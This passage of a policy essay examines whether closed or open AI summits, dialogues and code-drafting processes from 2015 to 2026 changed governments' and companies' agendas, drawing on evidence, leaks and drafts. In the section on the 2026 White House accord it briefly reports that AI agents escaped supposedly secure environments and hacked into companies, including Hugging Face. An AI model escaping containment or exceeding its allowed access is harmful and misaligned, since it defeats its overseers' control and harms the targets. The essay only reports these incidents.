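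Naurin's finding therefore gives reformers little reason to expect that livestreaming a roundtable would make companies more public-spirited. But it also weakens the assumption that executives in a private meeting with officials must be bargaining openly for their own interests. How executives argue depends largely on what the host expects of them. A minister who has to defend a policy in parliament and a president who has already ruled out a slowdown will want to hear different arguments.

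A lobbyist's public-spirited argument may not be sincere. Naurin's evidence is about the kinds of reasons people give, but when organisers promise candour, they mean that guests will admit things they would rather hide.

### From central bankers to AI executives

The Federal Reserve studies support a narrower kind of secrecy than many AI organisers have used. Before 1993, the committee published its members' names and votes, along with a short account of each meeting that didn't say who had made which remark. After the change, outsiders would eventually be able to read what each person had said, word for word. The results are a fairly good argument for something like the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous. They don't support hiding the guest list, the names of those who approved a text, or an unattributed summary of the arguments, because members spoke freely while the committee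 published the equivalent of all these.

A long delay before publication also seems to have done little to protect candour. The members changed their behaviour even though they knew that nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years. An organiser of AI meetings who promised to release a transcript naming the speakers in 2031 might well see the same effect, particularly among people early in their careers.

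The studies also do not justify a short guest list. Both teams compared how people talked under different publicity rules, and Hansen and colleagues deliberately kept to the same 19 officials. Neither team tested whether having fewer people, or only people of one kind, would have made the discussion franker.

Some differences between the committee and an AI meeting make it hard to predict whether privacy would matter more or less there:

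- Federal Reserve officials are colleagues, while AI executives are competitors. Closing the doors to journalists doesn't stop an executive's rivals from hearing about a failed safety test, and they may be the audience the executive fears most.
- The risk of a lawsuit or a fall in the share price gives an executive a reason to stay silent in any room that might leak, not only in public.
- The committee meets regularly, so its members get to know how far they can trust each other. Many guests at a summit are meeting for the first time.
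- The heads of large companies have long-established public positions. If reputation works as it did at the Federal Reserve, privacy should do most for junior people, such as a safety researcher two years into a job at a laboratory, and organisers rarely invite them.

Opening the formal session may also move the frank conversation elsewhere. In the week before a meeting, Greenspan used to visit the other Washington-based governors individually to explain his preferred decision. To check whether such conversations could explain their results, Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk beforehand. The effects were stronger in that group. AI summits offer many more such chances, because guests share hotels and dinners, and governments may settle the declaration weeks earlier, as they largely did for Bletchley.

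### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The case for privacy is strongest for Track II meetings. The clearest AI example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series where senior Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI. It began with the discussion that the Ditchley Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley, held shortly before the Bletchley summit. FAR.AI, a US AI safety research nonprofit, helped organise that discussion. The Safe AI Forum, which grew out of FAR.AI, has run the later meetings with other hosts, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank.

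IDAIS, as the series calls itself, published a statement after each of its first four meetings:

| Meeting | Date | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | Governments and developers should take coordinated global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | AI development should not cross certain red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good" that needs international cooperation |
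| Shanghai | July 2025 | Countries should cooperate to address misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend |

The Beijing text was quite specific, opposing the development of systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice participants then proposed a way to enforce those limits. Under the plan in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. States could also deny market access to companies that failed to meet global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for emergency preparedness and research into how to verify safety claims independently.

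These are requests to governments and companies, and they do not commit anybody to act. Still, they were harder for scientists from the two countries to agree on than the idea that AI should be beneficial, and the red lines are more specific than most of the Asilomar principles.

The scientists signed the statements that came out of the meetings, but the discussions that led to them stayed private. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto signed the Beijing and Venice ones.

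Chinese and Western scientists can't have needed that privacy to agree publicly that advanced AI is dangerous. In May 2023, five months before the first dialogue, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua all signed an open statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Privacy may well have helped with the details. In a closed session, a Chinese scientist could say that Beijing would never accept a certain kind of inspection, and an American could say the same of Washington, without seeming to criticise their own governments in public. Bargaining models like Stasavage's predict that such people would be more flexible in private. But without a record of the sessions or the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell whether anyone used this freedom, or whether the scientists arrived with much the same views and just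 needed a few days to write them down.

The choice of participants may also help explain the agreement, as with the vote at Asilomar in 2017. The dialogues brought together experts from different countries, but did much less to bring together people who share Hinton's fears and researchers who consider those fears exaggerated.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have compared what the same people said about AI in a closed meeting and in an open one. The only evidence is a few leaks and the word of organisers, who have an interest in the answer. Leaked accounts of the 2026 White House lunch suggest that executives did challenge each other there, but several of them had already quarrelled in public.

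Organisers could fairly easily produce better evidence by holding one session on the record and another under the Chatham House Rule, with the same guests and a similar question. Independent researchers could then count the disagreements, the questions and the admissions that went beyond a guest's public statements. Organisers would need to vary which session came first, since people may relax as a meeting goes on.

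Organisers could also record a closed meeting for historians. Berg's committee did this in 1975, and its tapes are a large part of why we know how the Asilomar statement passed. But the organisers would have to tell people about the recording, which might make the guests less candid. Federal Reserve officials spoke as freely as they did before 1993 partly because they believed the staff had destroyed the tapes.

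## What the meetings changed afterwards

To find out whether a closed meeting set priorities or recorded ones its guests already had, we have to compare what funders, companies and governments did next with what they would probably have done anyway. Even a complete recording would show only what people said at the meeting. Organisers are poor judges of a meeting's influence. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, describes its own Asilomar principles as "broadly recognized as formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance.

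### A four-part test

A meeting has a good claim to have changed the agenda if it meets four conditions:

- The item was marginal beforehand, so few decision-makers were spending time or money on it.
- The meeting took the item up, in a session or in its outcome text.
- People who made later decisions credited the meeting or reused its wording.
- No rival cause explains the change as well.

Ruling out rival causes is the hardest condition to meet, because the events that prompt a meeting also affect people who never attend it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on human extinction. After that, many governments would have done something about AI even without a summit. But these events don't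 explain why governments commissioned a scientific report rather than, say, setting up a licensing system. The case for crediting a meeting is therefore usually stronger for a particular measure than for the general rise in concern.

Hosts also like to announce measures just before a summit. The discussions at the summit can't have caused these measures, though the host may have sped them up for the occasion.

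The test misses some kinds of influence. An official who picks up an idea over dinner may never say where it came from, and when the organisers keep a subject off the programme, there is no later decision to trace.

The table ranks the main results by strength of evidence. It leaves out the condition that the meeting took up the item, because every meeting did.

| Result, strongest evidence first | Marginal before? | Credit or reused wording? | Main rival cause |
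|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants after Puerto Rico (2015) | Yes | Yes, from the main donor | Public warnings about AI in 2014 |
| International AI Safety Report after Bletchley (2023) | Yes | Yes, from its writers | Separate plans at the United Nations |
| Company safety frameworks after Bletchley and Seoul (2024) | Yes, outside three companies | Yes | Laws under discussion at the time |
| AI safety institutes after Bletchley | Not in Britain | Yes, from people close to the summits | Plans made before the summit |
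| Company conduct after the White House pledges of 2023 | Partly | Yes, in an executive order | Existing company practice |
| Audits after the White House accord of 2026 | Partly | Yes, but the deadlines are still ahead | The security incidents of 2026 |
| Policy after Asilomar (2017) | Mostly not | Yes, in a symbolic resolution | Earlier lists of principles |
| Laws after the Senate forums (2023) | Mostly not | Little | Bills and campaigns already under way |

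### The Puerto Rico grants

The Future of Life Institute held its first AI conference in San Juan over the first weekend of January 2015, without journalists and under the Chatham House Rule. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the programme had sessions on jobs, law and how soon anyone might build human-level AI. Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether AI might rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability.

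Soon afterwards the institute published an open letter with a list of research priorities. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Daniel Dewey of Oxford wrote the first draft, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, which also said the letter reflected many of the views at the conference. On 15 January, ten days after the conference ended, CSER (2015) announced that Musk was giving $10 million for mostly technical research.

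The institute then invited proposals and received about 300, worth about $100 million in total (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*). In July it chose 37 teams to share about $7 million.

Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that added $1.2 million to the programme, considered the programme's grants the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic research on AI safety. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that Musk was moved to fund the programme by seeing leading AI researchers agree that safety was important. Musk himself cited the letter when explaining his gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

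The best rival explanation is that Musk was already worried about AI. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the growth in mainstream attention to 2014, when Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* and both Musk and Stephen Hawking issued warnings. Musk was already an adviser to CSER, the Cambridge centre, and he might well have given money to somebody that year anyway. The conference and the letter better explain why the money went so quickly to an open competition for academics.

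The conference's effects are harder to separate from the letter's. The people who had signed impressed Musk, and the institute could have collected their signatures by email. Meeting the drafters in person presumably made some researchers more willing to sign, but nobody has shown how many.

About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed what the grants had achieved. The recipients had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's staff thought nine promising projects would probably not have happened without the programme. But eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who would quite likely have done similar work anyway, and some of the six policy projects might also have gone ahead without the programme. The staff had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as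 AI safety and carry on as before. The review's praise is less persuasive than its doubts, because Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the grants and let the Future of Life Institute check the review before publication.

The same review describes an effect on a funder outside the programme. A director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's call for proposals in one of the foundation's calls. This is good evidence of influence, but the influence came from a public letter, not from anything said in confidence. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* states that both the conference and the open letter inspired a letter on AI and the economy, which a group of economists and business leaders published later that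 year. That influence also came partly from a public text.

### The scientific report that Bletchley commissioned

Rishi Sunak, whose government hosted the Bletchley summit, proposed an international report on the science of AI in a speech on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. Britain couldn't carry out the idea alone. Ministers from the participating countries agreed to the report at the summit, and many of those countries later nominated experts to advise on it.

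An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), again traces its mandate to Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations.

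Without Bletchley, the world would probably still have had a report of this kind, but later. The United Nations had set up its own advisory body on AI that October, and that body went on to recommend a scientific panel. The panel published its first findings in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Bletchley report, also co-chairs the panel. The panel covers more subjects than the Bletchley report, including human rights, democracy, child safety and the environment.

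The Bletchley report has become narrower. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. The 2026 edition quotes the Bletchley Declaration's statement that particular risks arise at the "frontier", and says the narrower scope is meant to complement the UN panel. The British government also defended Bletchley's narrow scope by saying that other bodies were dealing with the wider risks. The argument is better this time because the UN panel exists and Bengio, who chairs the report, is also one of the panel's chairs.

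The report did not repeat all of the summit's omissions. Its 2026 edition has a section on the labour market, which no Bletchley roundtable covered. The report's senior advisers include Vidushi Marda and Marietje Schaake, who had both criticised the summit from inside.

The report clearly exists in its present form because of the summit, but it is much less clear that it has led any government to act differently.

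### Company frameworks and the Paris deadline

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. There, twenty companies each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks from a model the company would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. For example, a company might decide that a model must not be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It would test its models for that ability and add safeguards to any that had it. If the safeguards did not reduce the risk enough, the company had promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

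The summit commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The summits can at most have spread the practice to other companies.

There is fairly good evidence that the meetings changed what companies did. The companies had promised to present their frameworks at the Paris summit in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. The shared deadline explains why they published at the same time, which general concern about AI does not. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025.

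Compliance was incomplete. By November 2025, eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). It is also uncertain whether the published frameworks reduce risk.

Companies had another reason to write these frameworks, because legislators were considering similar requirements. In September 2025 California adopted a law that requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something similar. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) says that the European code built on the summit commitments. This isn't an outsider's assessment, since the memo's many authors included Bengio and Google DeepMind staff, and organisers of earlier summits attended the workshop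 that informed it. But the claim fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because European officials had a law to put into practice and the companies had already accepted a text the officials could adapt.

### Institutes that were already planned

Velasco and colleagues also credit the summits with creating national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. This is hard to accept in Britain's case. The government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on the subject in April 2023, and Sunak announced a British institute in the same speech in which he proposed the scientific report. The taskforce then became the institute.

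President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that told federal agencies to develop tests for AI. Speaking in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Harris announced a US institute. The United States evidently had the plan ready before the summit began, but the summit may have affected when it announced the institute and what it called it.

The case that the summits led to new institutes is stronger for the later ones. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had all attended Bletchley, and each set up an institute in 2024. The Seoul Declaration called for expanding the network. These governments were worried about AI because of ChatGPT, but they probably chose this kind of body because of the British and American examples.

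### How well companies kept the 2023 pledges

The White House pledges of July 2023 are the only commitments from these meetings that researchers have checked company by company in much detail. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight pledges into 30 items, such as whether a company pays people to report flaws in its AI systems. It scores each item one or zero for all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

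| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average of all companies | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

A company could have kept its promises and still scored zero, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The companies hadn't agreed to publish most of this information, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero for protecting model weights, but several of these mostly don't develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

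High scores don't show that the pledges worked either. OpenAI was already using outside testers before it signed, so it could score well without changing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report which actions they took because of a commitment, since outsiders mostly can't tell. They also criticise the White House for not setting up a way to monitor the pledges.

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. The signatories had promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information, and four of them founded this one five days later. Companies rarely create a new organisation in five days, so the four had probably planned it while negotiating the pledge. It is therefore unclear which led to the other.

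The pledges' clearest effect on government was the executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Biden's officials presented the order as building on the pledges, and it made part of that voluntary arrangement compulsory. But the same administration had arranged the pledges and may have wanted the rule all along. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

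### The accord's first deadlines

The White House accord of September 2026 had no timetable until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with Musk's SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they agreed:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
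| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The dates improve on the 2023 pledges, which gave outsiders no way to tell when a company was late. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment about boards is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet. All the commitments remain voluntary.

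The security incidents of 2026 explain much of the accord. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. One target of OpenAI's agents, in July, was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Members of Congress demanded urgent action. Basu called the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and the accord's promise about hacking fits that account.

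After that summer's events, the companies would probably have tightened their controls even without the White House lunch. The lunch more likely influenced the form of their response, since six competitors accepted the same four layers of control and then the same dates. The fairest test will be whether any signatory that had no outside auditor in September has one in January, and whether the auditor finds anything that the company then fixes.

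### California's resolution and later principles

The Asilomar principles received the most explicit endorsement of any text discussed here. On 30 August 2018 the California legislature adopted a resolution supporting all 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. The resolution had more than 60 co-authors in the Assembly, and nobody in either chamber voted against it.

California's resolution endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles was easy to support because it required nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

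In 2023 a member of the Assembly introduced an almost identical resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) attributes the renewed interest to recent advances in AI and public fears about them, citing ChatGPT and the extinction statement. The old text was useful to a legislator who wanted to respond to those fears, but it hadn't created them. The committee also listed four other California bills on AI that year, including one that would have required the state to inventory its high-risk automated decision systems. It didn't attribute any of them to the Asilomar principles, and two had already stalled over their cost.

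Later lists of principles have much in common with the Asilomar list. The OECD principles, which dozens of governments adopted in 2019, also call for safety, transparency, accountability and respect for human rights. But the Asilomar organisers compiled their list from earlier reports, so the similarity may come from shared sources. An unusual principle that appeared in both lists would be better evidence of influence, but the OECD list includes none of Asilomar's most distinctive ones, which were about superintelligence, self-improving systems and not assuming limits to AI's capabilities.

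OpenAI's charter of April 2018 is a closer match to the Asilomar principles. The fifth principle asks developers to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Sam Altman attended the Asilomar conference, but the charter doesn't mention it, and OpenAI had worried about the outcome of the race to build AI since its founding in 2015.

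Asilomar may have mattered more by making AI safety respectable among researchers, as Scott Alexander thought at the time. But the Puerto Rico letter had already started to do that two years earlier.

### What Congress did with the Senate roadmap

The Senate forums had the best opportunity to affect the law because legislators hosted them, but they had the least visible effect. The Congress that received the roadmap in May 2024 ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive AI law or the federal privacy law that the four senators supported. It didn't provide the $32 billion a year for research either.

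Maria Cantwell had said that the first forum was speeding up her committee's work. In July 2024 the committee approved several AI bills, including one that would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Cantwell had introduced that bill in April, before the roadmap came out. The forums may have helped the committee write it, but it never passed the Senate, so it is weak evidence that they changed the agenda.

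The nearest thing to a success is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The roadmap had asked committees to consider legislation on this, but other events explain the Act at least as well. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the law, and in January 2024 fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread to millions of people.

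Schumer could fairly answer that the forums were meant to educate senators, and that a better-informed Senate might write better laws years later. Nobody seems to have tested this, for example by comparing the later bills and votes of senators who attended regularly with those of senators who stayed away.

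## What happened when summits and drafting were opened

People left out of Bletchley and the Senate forums complained that they had no say in the texts. Governments have since tried including more people. France consulted the public online and then invited more than 1,000 people to a summit in Paris in February 2025. India let anyone attend its summit in New Delhi a year later. Between September 2024 and July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a code of practice for AI companies while about a thousand participants commented on their drafts.

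Opening the summits and drafting to more participants put some subjects back on the agenda, as we would expect if short guest lists keep subjects off it. But other subjects disappeared, and the new participants rarely controlled the wording.

### What the public asked for before Paris

For seven weeks in autumn 2024, the French organisers ran an online consultation that anyone could join. They asked a single question, which became the title of the consultation's report. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports that 11,661 participants submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes on them. Analysts grouped the proposals with clear majorities into 15 popular ideas, including keeping AI under human control and strengthening the law on how people use it. Voters were divided on 14 proposals to stop using AI altogether.

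The AI governance nonprofit The Future Society consulted experts separately, questioning more than 200 academics, charities, unions and scientific organisations, as it describes in *Citizens and Experts Unite*. Priorities from the two consultations included a report card on whether companies had kept their commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight. Participants chose to take part, so the results don't show what the French public thought, but they do show what the organisers had heard before the summit.

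The partners who ran the consultations presented the results on 9 December, according to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*. The summit's draft statement is dated 30 January, and Transformer's *Leaked* printed it in full the week before the summit. The final text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website differs only in small corrections and the number of countries. None of the thousand guests in Paris changed the wording, and the guests at Bletchley also had no chance to amend the declaration there.

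Some subjects did enter the text. Bletchley had no roundtable on work, but the Paris statement promises a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. It also mentions market concentration and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use. Nick Moës, who ran The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory matched recommendations from the consultation. That match is the best evidence that the consultation influenced the statement, although France had its own reasons to discuss energy, since President Macron was promoting the country's nuclear electricity to investors. Participants had also supported mandatory efficiency standards for companies, but the statement contains none.

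The Paris statement also lacks the report card and the thresholds. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments had agreed to work out when the risk from a model would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. The Paris statement only "notes" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

### The complaint about safety and the two refusals

Many people who worked on extreme risks thought that Paris had wasted the start made at Bletchley. The first full edition of the international scientific report had come out the week before, but the organisers gave it only a side event. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes participants hastily arranging talks on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Stuart Russell called the summit statement's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of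 an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

The host's view explains the omission of safety better than wider participation does. The people consulted had asked for human control and oversight thresholds, but Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

Some critics of Bletchley, including the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from the safety framing, though the three were disappointed with the summit overall. But the focus did not shift from extreme risks to present harms, since RUSI found that discussion of present harms was muted too. Much of the attention went to investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI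 Action Summit*.

The Canadian government lists 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain. A British spokesperson said the statement wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't address harder questions of national security. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Transformer had predicted the American objection when it published the leaked draft, so the organisers had several days' warning, but they kept the text.

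Jessica Galissaire, an expert quoted by Euronews (2025), blamed the weak wording on the number of countries involved, since they could agree only on what all of them would accept. This is probably part of the explanation, but the Paris text was specific enough about inclusion and the environment to lose American support, so the organisers had not simply cut everything that somebody disliked.

### New Delhi's open doors

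India went much further in opening the venue. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives the official figure of 600,000 participants and describes the summit as the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. Visitors included many young Indians who were using AI to start businesses or social projects. Devex's *The Global South demands a voice on AI at India summit* reports that one UN Foundation official found their conversations "amazing".

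The programme also gave more room to the concerns of poorer countries. The declaration is largely about affordable access to AI, skills and the spread of useful applications. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes a separate voluntary commitment by organisations and governments to help test AI systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings. These subjects would have suited the Indian government even at a closed summit, so openness alone does not explain their prominence.

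The declaration itself went through a channel that visitors couldn't enter. European Union papers show part of it:

| Date in 2026 | What happened to the text |
|---|---|
| 15 January | A paper tells EU governments that the European Commission intends to join the discussions |
| 10 February | EU governments receive a revised text, marked as restricted |
| 13 February | They receive the text that the Commission is to endorse |
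| 19 February | Leaders meet in New Delhi |
| 20 February | India's IT minister won't tell reporters what the declaration says |
| 21 February | India publishes it |

The Council of the EU's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, differs from the final version only in spelling, grammar and the list of countries. The minister delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He promised to share the contents "transparently" the next day, but by then the text had been settled for over a week and the visitors could no longer affect it.

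DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that an "AI Safety Commons" became a "Trusted AI Commons" earlier in the negotiations. The consultancy attributes the softer wording to external pressure but doesn't name a government. The final text on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade contains the word "voluntary" ten times but doesn't mention "safety", "risk" or "rights".

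That helps to explain its 89 endorsers, which include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Amnesty International complained that the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop harmful practices. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) lists concerns including predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. People had raised two of these in the open letter and the civil society statement at Bletchley. Attendance had grown enormously since then, but they still had not received the promises they wanted.

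### What civil society could do in New Delhi

Charities and academics had more opportunities to take part in New Delhi than at Bletchley. The Indian government set up working groups and accredited events hosted by outside organisations, and some civil society sessions were part of the main programme. Hickok, Mohan and two colleagues, who took part in this work, acknowledge these gains in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026). Their side event brought together more than 400 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society.

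But they thought the host had granted this space and could limit it. Officials didn't admit civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, made the same criticism at the summit. She also pointed out that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. The panel she spoke on was held in a distant room, in the last slot on the last day.

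Hickok and colleagues call the result a "participation paradox" because organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but not to set the agenda or make decisions. Hickok and colleagues have an interest in a larger role for groups like theirs, but the EU papers support their central point, since the governments had a finished text before the public sessions began.

Some groups therefore question whether to attend. AI Now Institute (2026) warned before the summit that voluntary agreements can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as usual. Attending lets a group object in person, but it may also help the organiser advertise the event as inclusive.

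### A thousand participants and thirteen drafters

The European Union opened the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets out one way for companies that make general-purpose AI models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign get more legal certainty and less paperwork, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

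Work on the EU AI Code of Practice began in September 2024. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to lead the groups and write the text. The experts published three drafts, revising each after participants commented on it, and the final version came out in July 2025.

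That gave outsiders far more to work with than any of the summits had. They could object to a particular sentence and see whether it was still there in the next draft. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the AI Act didn't even require the Commission to include civil society.

The meetings were less open than the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes how they worked. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. During the meeting, participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. The head of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants, didn't get one, and wrote down names from the screen to look for allies.

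Companies that make the models had separate workshops with the groups' chairs. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. Other participants said they never received the promised minutes. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

Trade secrets could justify closing part of a workshop, but they don't explain why the other participants didn't receive even redacted minutes.

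### What changed between the second and third drafts

The successive drafts allow a before-and-after comparison that outsiders can't make for the White House accord:

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets from other suppliers | Carry out copyright due diligence | "Make reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
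| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibit them | "Make reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination, using identical wording in lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. This evidence comes closer to meeting Daniel Carpenter's test for capture than most of the evidence about AI summits, because it identifies the change, its direction and two companies that wanted it.

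This doesn't prove that their request caused the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and a drafter could honestly think that discrimination, which simpler systems also cause, didn't fit. The politics also changed between the two drafts. Donald Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the Commission promised to implement the Act in an "innovation-friendly" way. Kroet (2025) reports that the US government later sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

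Google thought the process favoured its critics, and told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Rights groups said the companies had privileged access. Both accounts may be accurate, because the companies were a small minority in the large meetings but had the chairs' attention in the small ones. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, objected to the rules themselves, which it said could be overly prescriptive and hamper innovation in Europe.

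Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports a different complaint, from people who praised the inclusive process but found it too fast and too technical to follow. Charities often had only one or two people to cover all the groups, while a large company could assign a policy team. Publishing a long draft with a short deadline favours organisations that have the staff to read it, even though everyone has the same right to comment.

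The experts wrote the final version in private. Nemitz and Oueslati say that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access at this stage. The final code requires companies to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It does not put discrimination back on the mandatory list.

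The companies' main advantage was that they could refuse to sign. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the code would be "a joke". Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text was closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first version, though it still had concerns. Meta refused to sign. A thousand people could comment on the code, but none of the charities or authors' groups among them could threaten its success by leaving. The drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out.

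### Did drafting power move?

The processes can be compared by who settled the text and when everyone else could read it:

| Process | Who could take part | Who settled the text | When outsiders could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | About 150 guests | Governments | When the summit opened, apart from leaked extracts |
| White House accord, 2026 | About 30 guests | Company leaders and White House officials | The night they signed it |
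| Paris summit, 2025 | Over 1,000 guests, after a public consultation | The French organisers and other governments | The week before, through a leak |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Anyone, on most days | Governments | Two days after the leaders met |
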